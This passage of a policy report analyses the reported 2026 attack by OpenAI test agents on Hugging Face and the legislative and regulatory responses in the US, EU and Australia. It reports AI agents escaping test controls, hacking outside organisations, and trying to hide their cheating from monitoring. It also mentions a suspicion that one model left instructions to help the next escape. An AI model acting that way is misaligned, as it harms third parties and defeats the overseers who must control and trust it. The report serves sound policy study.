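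Liability also works poorly for near misses. Suppose 99 out of 100 escapes do $1 million of damage each and the other does $10 billion. The average damage is about $101 million per escape, but a company will usually pay only $1 million. It still has a strong reason to be careful if it expects to pay the full $10 billion for the worst one. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, its expected bill per escape falls to about $21 million, roughly a fifth of the average harm. This is one argument for supplementing liability with safety rules or compulsory insurance.

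Blaming OpenAI does not settle whether the law should change, just as blaming Massey Energy did not settle it after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion. But supporters of new rules can point to Anthropic's escapes as evidence that the problem goes beyond one careless company.

### Defenders and open models

Hugging Face used AI to work out what the intruder had done. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the work involved submitting real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they thought would normally take days.

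Supporters of open models quickly took up this story. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, in favour of open-weight models. The letter argued that such models help defenders, but most of it was about economic growth and competition. A few days later Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer judged the alliance to be mostly a lobbying effort.

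The letter was part of a dispute that had begun before anyone knew about OpenAI's role. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The attack gave companies that already opposed limits on open-weight models a new, concrete argument. OpenAI later signed the letter, although it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models.

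Hugging Face's account is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

AI companies could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models. But Hugging Face's staff also wanted to keep stolen passwords and attack data on their own computers, which open models allow. Their experience is therefore a fair argument against banning the open models that defenders already use.

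The attack is a weaker argument for releasing much more powerful open-weight models. The attackers were closed models under one company's control, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. Nobody could do that with a downloaded copy. In their letter, the companies concede that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. The case can't show whether wider release would help defenders more than attackers.

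Of the five readings, the open-model argument has the clearest potential to loosen rules. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Someone who accepts the argument could respond to an AI attack by asking the government to drop that condition.

### Exaggeration or hoax

When Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, posted about the incident on the social network Bluesky, some users replied that it was a marketing stunt. They argued that a company that needs investors benefits from stories about its models' power. Others said that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the people who wrote the prompt. A third group thought the models were imitating the hacker stories in their training data.

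The idea of a staged attack doesn't fit the order of events. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, reported it to the police and made it public before OpenAI admitted any part in it. METR and Redwood then studied the agents' records. A milder suspicion is more reasonable, because OpenAI does benefit if people remember its models' brilliance more than its failure to watch them. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, doubted that any such benefit would outweigh the risk of having a model that OpenAI could not control and that might attack other companies.

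Sceptics can also point to gaps in the public evidence. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini notes, so outsiders can't check whether its wording encouraged the break-in. The company also asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warnings. These gaps are reasons to demand more disclosure, but not to doubt that the break-in happened.

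Whether the agents had intentions matters little to a company whose data they took, but it could matter in court, for the reason Ohm gave. If the agents learned this behaviour from fiction, developers would still have to find a way to stop it.

People who dismiss the attack can affect policy without winning the argument. Like the defenders of existing policy whom Birkland describes, they benefit if everyone else loses interest. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, complicated their case by pointing out that many incidents with AI agents may never become public. If so, the known cases understate the problem, though nobody can count the undisclosed ones.

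### The race with China

Some senators accepted that the attack was serious but worried more about falling behind China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted better safeguards but no halt to development, because she did not expect China to stop if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that limits on American companies would put the country at a disadvantage if China did not adopt similar ones.

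The attack provides almost no evidence on this question. American agents attacked an American company, and the main Chinese contribution was the model Hugging Face used to help investigate. The argument would have been the same after any other AI accident. It may still be right, because a country deciding whether to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run loose in an economy it controls so tightly. His doubt is plausible for agents that threaten public order in China, but less convincing for secret military or laboratory work, where the government might accept more risk to keep up with the United States.

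More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They accepted that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. An agreement to slow down would require each side to verify that the other was keeping to it. The letter was mainly about AI systems that could automate AI research, but the Center for AI Safety linked the letter's concerns to the attack.

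Ernst's position also shows that people can talk about a race with China without opposing every rule. Requiring companies to isolate dangerous tests might delay them only a little, whereas a pause would delay them a great deal, so the fear of China is a much stronger objection to a pause than to an isolation requirement.

### Which readings had support before the attack?

US officials were used to thinking about AI as an economic and strategic contest. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. The great majority of the events and statistics that the documents cited as reasons to act were economic or geopolitical, and very few concerned social or ethical harm.

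The solutions officials proposed were likewise mostly more research, better access to data, more skilled workers and a response to military threats. The documents discussed ethics a good deal, but Schiff found that broad statements often failed to become specific policies. Even proposals for trustworthy AI were often meant to persuade more consumers to use it.

The arguments about China and American leadership therefore fitted official habits that were at least six years old. People who wanted binding limits had to persuade officials both to see AI in a new way and to adopt a new rule. But the documents all predate ChatGPT, so a study of them can't show what officials believed in 2026. As formal strategies, they may also leave out worries that officials discussed in private.

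By the time of the attack, more people were sceptical of AI, though they disagreed about why. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, who saw "two big buckets" of concerns: immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental illness, and long-term and existential risks. State legislators were mostly working on the immediate harms. The attack fits better with the long-term risks, but it gave both camps a reason to make AI companies liable. Hawley, for example, used warnings about existential risk to support an inquiry into one company's conduct.

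The groups' responses mostly fit the coalition framework. The Center for AI Safety already thought that AI was hard to control, and companies that build on open models already opposed limits on them. OpenAI is the hardest case to classify. It accepted its critics' language and changed its internal practices, which count as details in the framework, but it did not call for a law that would bind it. Public statements made after the attack don't show who changed their minds. Researchers would need the same people's answers from before and after the attack to find that out, much as Chen and Kappelman used legislators' votes to study mass shootings.

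Members of Congress did not divide neatly by party in how they explained the attack. ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that senators from both parties demanded answers from OpenAI. At the hearing, a Republican and a Democrat shared the worry about China, while another Democrat challenged it. Positions were much less fixed along party lines than in the debate over guns, but that may change. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes how American policymaking on AI had already begun to divide by party after an apparently bipartisan start.

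## What did governments do after the 2026 AI incidents?

By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. Members had introduced many bills, and the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. California and the European Union had AI safety laws that might apply to the incidents, but they had passed those laws before the attack.

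Officials were responding to a series of incidents. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September that models had hacked other organisations during tests. In late September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and OpenAI said its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways.

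| Date in 2026 | Official response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House "kill switch" bill | Proposal |
| August | House Democrats ask for answers and hearings | Attention |
| 3 September | House bill on the security of AI agents | Proposal |
| September | Senate hearing on the attack | Attention |
| September | Senate talks on a safety bill gain momentum, then stall | Proposal |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary commitment |
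| 4 October | President Trump announces an AI task force | Attention |
| 3 December | White House announces a year-end deadline for outside auditors | Voluntary commitment |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal investigations | Possible enforcement of an existing law |

### Questions and hearings

In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain the escapes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. House Democrats gave OpenAI until 24 August to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

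Democrats were in the minority, so they could ask for hearings but not call them. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) reports that three members of Congress each asked for a hearing on the attack, and that 20 representatives wrote to the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. One congressional staffer said the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

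Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee held a hearing in September to question experts about the attack. Hawley also worked on a liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. In October, senior House Democrats asked five AI companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their systems had acted in unintended ways.

A House subcommittee held another AI hearing on 1 December, but it was about how AI improves American lives and advances discovery. The witness list in the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) includes a co-founder of a biotechnology company and the mathematician Terence Tao, but nobody from a leading AI developer or a safety organisation. Researchers who measure agenda change by counting AI hearings would include this one and so overstate how much attention Congress gave to the risks.

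### Two bills written for rogue agents

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI's admission, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill would require the most powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to stop or slow models it considered too dangerous. The sponsors probably began writing it before the attack, because two days is very little time to write a bill.

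The power to order a shutdown would have been of limited use in July, because the department would not have known which company to order during the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission. The power would be more useful against a developer that knew its model was dangerous and refused to act.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 3 September, takes a milder approach. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Those organisations would keep an inventory of their agents, check what they do and record it in logs that nobody can alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts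 to meet them.

The Alliance for Secure AI and several technology companies, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks, support the bill. Better logs might have helped OpenAI understand its agents sooner. But an inventory at Hugging Face would not have listed the attacking agents, which belonged to another company. OpenAI had also ignored warnings from tools it already had.

Other bills went further. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce an AI kill switch bill in the Senate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none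 of the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills had a timetable for a vote.

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the bills had enough support to pass.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The bill with the best chance of passing had not yet been published. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They were building on a bill by Thune and Klobuchar that the committee had approved in the previous Congress.

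The negotiators considered giving AI developers a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

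On 10 September, Gold expected senators to introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Senators Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

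Part of the dispute was about who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks but wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

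Cruz had also cancelled a committee meeting on AI bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In late September he said he was frustrated that the committee could not vote on the bill before the election unless the parties reached an agreement.

### How one bill could both tighten and loosen the rules

The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Efforts to do this began before the attack. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were already seeking support in November 2025 for blocking the enforcement of these laws. In June 2026, a month before the attack, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

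In return, the largest developers would have to publish how they manage dangerous models and whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Some state legislatures made similar trades between old and new rules after shootings and during the pandemic.

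Trading state duties for federal ones could tighten or loosen the rules, depending on where a company operates and what the federal duties turn out to be. Almost any federal duty would be new for a developer in a state with no law on advanced AI. A developer covered by California's law would gain some duties and lose others. The audits could improve safety more than the state duties they replace, but only if the auditors are independent and someone acts on their findings.

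Such a bill might also freeze state laws before its federal duty takes effect. The freeze can begin when the president signs the bill, while a federal duty often has to wait for an agency to write the details. In December 2026, companies were still waiting for the main rule under the 2022 cyber incident reporting law. If a federal AI duty took that long, a three-year freeze would expire before the duty began. A bill could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules are ready.

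Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument, because companies that sell the same model nationwide would otherwise have to follow up to 50 sets of rules. A strong national law would also protect people in states that have passed no law of their own. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, but she did not reject it outright.

Preemption still divided people who wanted stricter rules. It made the Obernolte and Trahan bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call. In June, one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Trahan called the bill only a start. The same kind of dispute had held up oil spill legislation before the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

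### The White House accord

President Trump at first dismissed the danger as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", writing on social media in mid-September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Two weeks earlier, American officials had urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, according to Sabin.

On 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to systems that outperform people. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

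The commitments became more specific on 3 December. According to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have common standards to check against.

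Audits of internal controls could address what went wrong in July better than some of the bills would, because an auditor who looked at how OpenAI isolated its tests and handled alerts might have found the problem. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors.

The US nuclear industry's self-inspection scheme worked partly because a regulator could step in when a company ignored the scheme. The threat of government intervention behind the AI accord is weaker. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, Reuters reported, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A Congress that wants to regulate could give the companies another reason to keep their promises.

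The Senate talks had already stalled when Trump signed the accord, so the signing can't have stalled them by easing the pressure on Congress. Senators might still have expected such a deal, because Johnson had announced on 15 September that AI leaders would be summoned to the White House.

### California, Europe and Australia

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Under the Act, loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack caused neither, so it did not qualify on that ground.

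The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating. However, the deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue either way about that. The Act also excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception, but this exclusion might not apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

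Reporting would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI admitted responsibility two days after its internal alert. It could have mattered more in the cases that stayed secret. Irwin recounts that in May OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board, and that company officials knew for weeks before the public did. That incident apparently injured nobody either, so the same gap in the Act could have let the company avoid reporting it.

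Another part of the Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, may be more useful. If OpenAI kept developing a model after its own policy required it to stop, the state might have a case without proving that anyone was hurt. But the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

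The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a July amendment that delayed other parts of the Act, did not postpone these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

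A binding decision at the end of an investigation would be a policy change, but the investigation alone is not. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests. If so, Europe's law has much the same weakness as a rule that covers only released models. Otherwise, the Commission could impose stricter duties on the companies without a new law, much as the US pipeline regulator did after the Colonial attack.

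On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, 14 weeks after the breach, following a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The site held only totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information.

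In November, Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI. The government had announced plans by then, but they are proposals, not binding rules. The delay in disclosure had exposed a specific gap, much as Soviet silence did after Chernobyl. A duty to tell governments promptly when an agent enters their systems would be short and easy to explain.

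### The midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November. According to a 19 November letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), the party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

The election showed that voters cared about AI, but it is less clear that they were voting for AI safety. More than half called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). That question combines AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effect on electricity bills. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

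Support for some kind of regulation is much clearer. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But support for guardrails does not show whether people would prefer audits, a pause or lawsuits, and Congress would have to choose among such measures.

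AI policy also became part of the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer. Hickenlooper had asked for a "day-one plan" for regulation and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. In reply, Van Hollen promised to bring forward bills on mandatory independent evaluations and liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's stated priorities include protecting consumers from higher energy costs.

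Hickenlooper and Van Hollen each proposed a new committee on AI. A committee can build expertise and keep an issue on the agenda between incidents, but it can also let members look busy without passing anything. In 2023 Schumer kept much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, which Hickok and Rotenberg regard as a serious mistake, and no general AI law followed.

The new majority will be able to hold hearings without Republican support. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, and that Trahan will seek independent evaluations and clearer liability. Passing a law will be harder because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so even 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so in the Senate those 56 Democrats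 would need 11 Republicans if every senator voted.

Democrats could try to avoid a veto by adding AI rules to a bill that must pass every year. That worked for many of the cyber commission's proposals in 2020, but the rail safety bill still hasn't passed, and neither has the transport bill meant to include it.

### Why was there no federal law by December?

Congress may not have had enough time to pass a law. Several earlier disasters led to federal laws, but most took longer than four and a half months.

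| Event | Law | Months until it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA Patriot Act | Under 2 |
| Sago mine explosion, 2006 | Mine safety law | 5 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Food and drug law | 8 |
| Farmington mine explosion, 1968 | Mine safety law | 13 |
| SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Cyber incident reporting law | 15 |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 |
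| Bhopal leak, 1984 | Chemical disclosure law | 22 |

Only one of the seven laws, the Patriot Act, had passed after four and a half months, and it was not a safety rule. Suppose that in July someone gave a federal AI safety law a 50% chance of eventually passing and expected it to follow the schedule of these seven laws. The absence of a law in December should lower that estimate only to about 46%. If there were still no law in December 2027, after 17 months, the estimate should fall to about 13%.

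This calculation doesn't show what the first estimate should have been, because the table leaves out disasters that led to no federal law, such as the Upper Big Branch explosion and the East Palestine derailment. Lack of time also doesn't explain why the Senate negotiators, who had a bill from the previous Congress to start from, could not agree on a text.

The attack also came when Congress had little time to legislate. Irwin counted about eight working weeks left in 2026 for the Senate, three of them before the election, and six for the House, with only one before the election. Members were also dealing with a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns. These pressures help explain why no bill got a vote in the autumn. They explain less about the talks, since Cruz said the lack of an agreement between the parties had held up the bill. An election can also speed a bill up, as it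 seems to have done for rail safety earlier that year.

The small amount of visible harm probably mattered too. Nobody died in the known incidents, and most people would not have noticed them without the news. Schumer's attention to electricity costs fits this explanation, since voters see those costs on their bills. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. But no comparable AI attack with many victims has occurred, so nobody can say how much faster Congress would have moved in response to one.

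There is less direct evidence about industry influence. Stan's account relies partly on a lobbyist involved in the talks, which shows that industry had access but not that it changed the outcome. Johnson thought companies could "self-regulate", which is what many companies would prefer. However, technology firms supported the Stop Rogue AI Act, which did not pass either. Lobbying records for the autumn and the drafts the senators exchanged would be better evidence than public statements.

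Party control explains some of the delay, especially in the House, where the speaker opposed new limits and Democrats could not call a hearing. But Republicans sponsored or negotiated several of the main bills, and House Democrats rejected the Obernolte and Trahan draft within hours of its release in June, according to Tech Times.

A lack of legal authority may have mattered as much as any of these factors. Clear authority let the pipeline regulator act quickly after the Colonial attack, but no federal agency seems to have had similar authority over tests inside AI companies. Several of the bills would have created it. Without it, any binding federal response had to go through Congress.

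What the new Congress does will help distinguish between some of these explanations. If Trump vetoes a safety bill that it passes, party control of the presidency will look like the main obstacle. If Democrats control both chambers and still can't agree on preemption or on who should test the models, their disagreements in 2026 will look more important than the calendar.

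## Why did some AI harms lead quickly to new laws?

Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes in May 2025, but by December 2026 it had passed none in response to that year's rogue AI agents. The European Union has since banned AI systems that undress people in photographs, and California regulates chatbots that act as companions to teenagers. These laws are the best evidence that harm from AI can lead to binding rules. Driverless cars have also hurt people, but they have not led to a general federal safety law in the United States.

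### Sexual deepfakes in the United States

In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been sharing AI-generated nude images of female classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes the aftermath. Parents organised and demanded more from the school. The police opened an investigation but recovered no images. A 14-year-old, who said someone had altered photos of more than 30 girls, founded a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. A Democrat and a Republican reintroduced a bill in the House to make sharing such images a crime.

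The same month, a classmate circulated fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. The images stayed on Snapchat for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. In June 2024, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the victim complains. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and several large technology companies supported it. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Cruz and Klobuchar's talks on a broader AI safety bill stalled in 2026.

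The Act took 19 months, slightly longer than the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and platforms then had another year to set up their removal systems. After about a decade of campaigning, nearly every state already banned sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress mostly had to write a national version that covered fakes.

Richards and colleagues criticised the deepfake debate for focusing on the people who make and share the images and overlooking the platforms that hide their identities. Their paper appeared days before Trump signed the Act, which partly addresses this criticism by requiring platforms to remove images. The Act places no duty on companies that make the AI tools. Free-speech groups objected that platforms might delete lawful images because they would have little time to check complaints.

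### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and users of the social network X began making realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), a Paris non-profit estimated that Grok generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. Eunews reports a higher estimate of 3 million in eleven days, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The first figure is a minimum, which may explain part of the gap.

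The European Commission called the images "clearly illegal" and investigated X under the EU's law on online platforms. But in March it confirmed that no EU law banned AI systems capable of making them. According to The Next Web, France and Spain had pushed to include a ban in a pending amendment to the AI Act, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the amendment if the ban was left out.

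The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids companies to market an AI system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also forbids marketing a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material if the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Finally, it bans deliberately using any AI system to make the material. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

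Most AI companies will need to do little to comply with the EU ban on AI nudifiers. Markéta Gregorová, a Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the amendment, says in Soares (2026), *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that most companies already try to prevent such images. Enforcement may be harder, because in June only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority to police the market, and several of those were still waiting for national laws that would let them act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

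### Did the scandal cause the whole amendment?

The ban is a small part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that mainly loosened the AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a machine. The Omnibus postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for stand-alone systems and by a year, to August 2028, for systems built into products. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component and weakened companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI.

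The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, more than a month before Grok gained its new feature, so the Grok scandal can't have caused it. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, report that the proposal followed pressure from large technology companies. The European Union gives a different reason in the law itself, saying that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Both explanations could be true, because missing standards make it hard for companies to obey the law and also help those that want more time.

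The scandal almost certainly caused the ban to appear in this law. In *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) writes that governments and parliamentary committees added the ban in March 2026. The ban might have come later anyway, since the Commission was already reviewing which uses of AI to prohibit. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members who pushed for the ban, told Columbia Gorge News that it was "not just about individual scandals like Grok".

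The ban may also have helped the delay to pass, though the delay would probably have passed without it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members leading the negotiations, says in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that the compromise which won over a majority included the ban. The Greens called the Omnibus deregulation but claimed credit for the ban in Greens/EFA's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU*. That looks like a trade of looser rules for a narrow new one. But governments and the main parties agreed on the delay, and the final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

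The delay more clearly helped the ban. Legislators wanted to finish the Omnibus before the high-risk duties began in August 2026, so a ban attached to it could move at the same speed. The ban became law about seven months after the scandal began, while the AI Act had taken more than three years. The scandal produced a popular proposal when a bill was already moving for other reasons.

### Chatbots and teenagers

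In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family.

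New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California followed in October. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide, and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's law also protects children against sexual content and lets people sue if they are harmed. A state senator had introduced the California bill in January 2025, so it was well advanced when the Raine family sued.

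On the day he signed that bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter one. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might stop children from using these tools altogether. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. Both bills followed the same deaths and public attention, so the outcomes probably differed because of what the bills required.

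Companies also made voluntary changes. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI promised stronger protections for teenagers after Raine's death, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists these protections as announced but unconfirmed.

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. Parents testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, and the next month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. As of mid-September 2026, neither it nor the other AI bills before Congress had the support to pass. But child safety has unusual protection in the fight over preemption. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI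 laws but leave child safety laws alone. The order made no such exception for state laws on frontier models.

### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state within days. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

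Congress was already considering a law on driverless cars when the crash killed Herzberg. In 2017 the House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have made companies submit safety assessments, let them sell many more cars that did not meet existing standards, and overridden some state rules. The Senate version stalled in 2018. Several Democratic senators had objected to it before the crash, so Herzberg's death probably strengthened existing opposition. If so, the accident helped stop a bill that would have loosened many of the rules.

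On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Federal regulators later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

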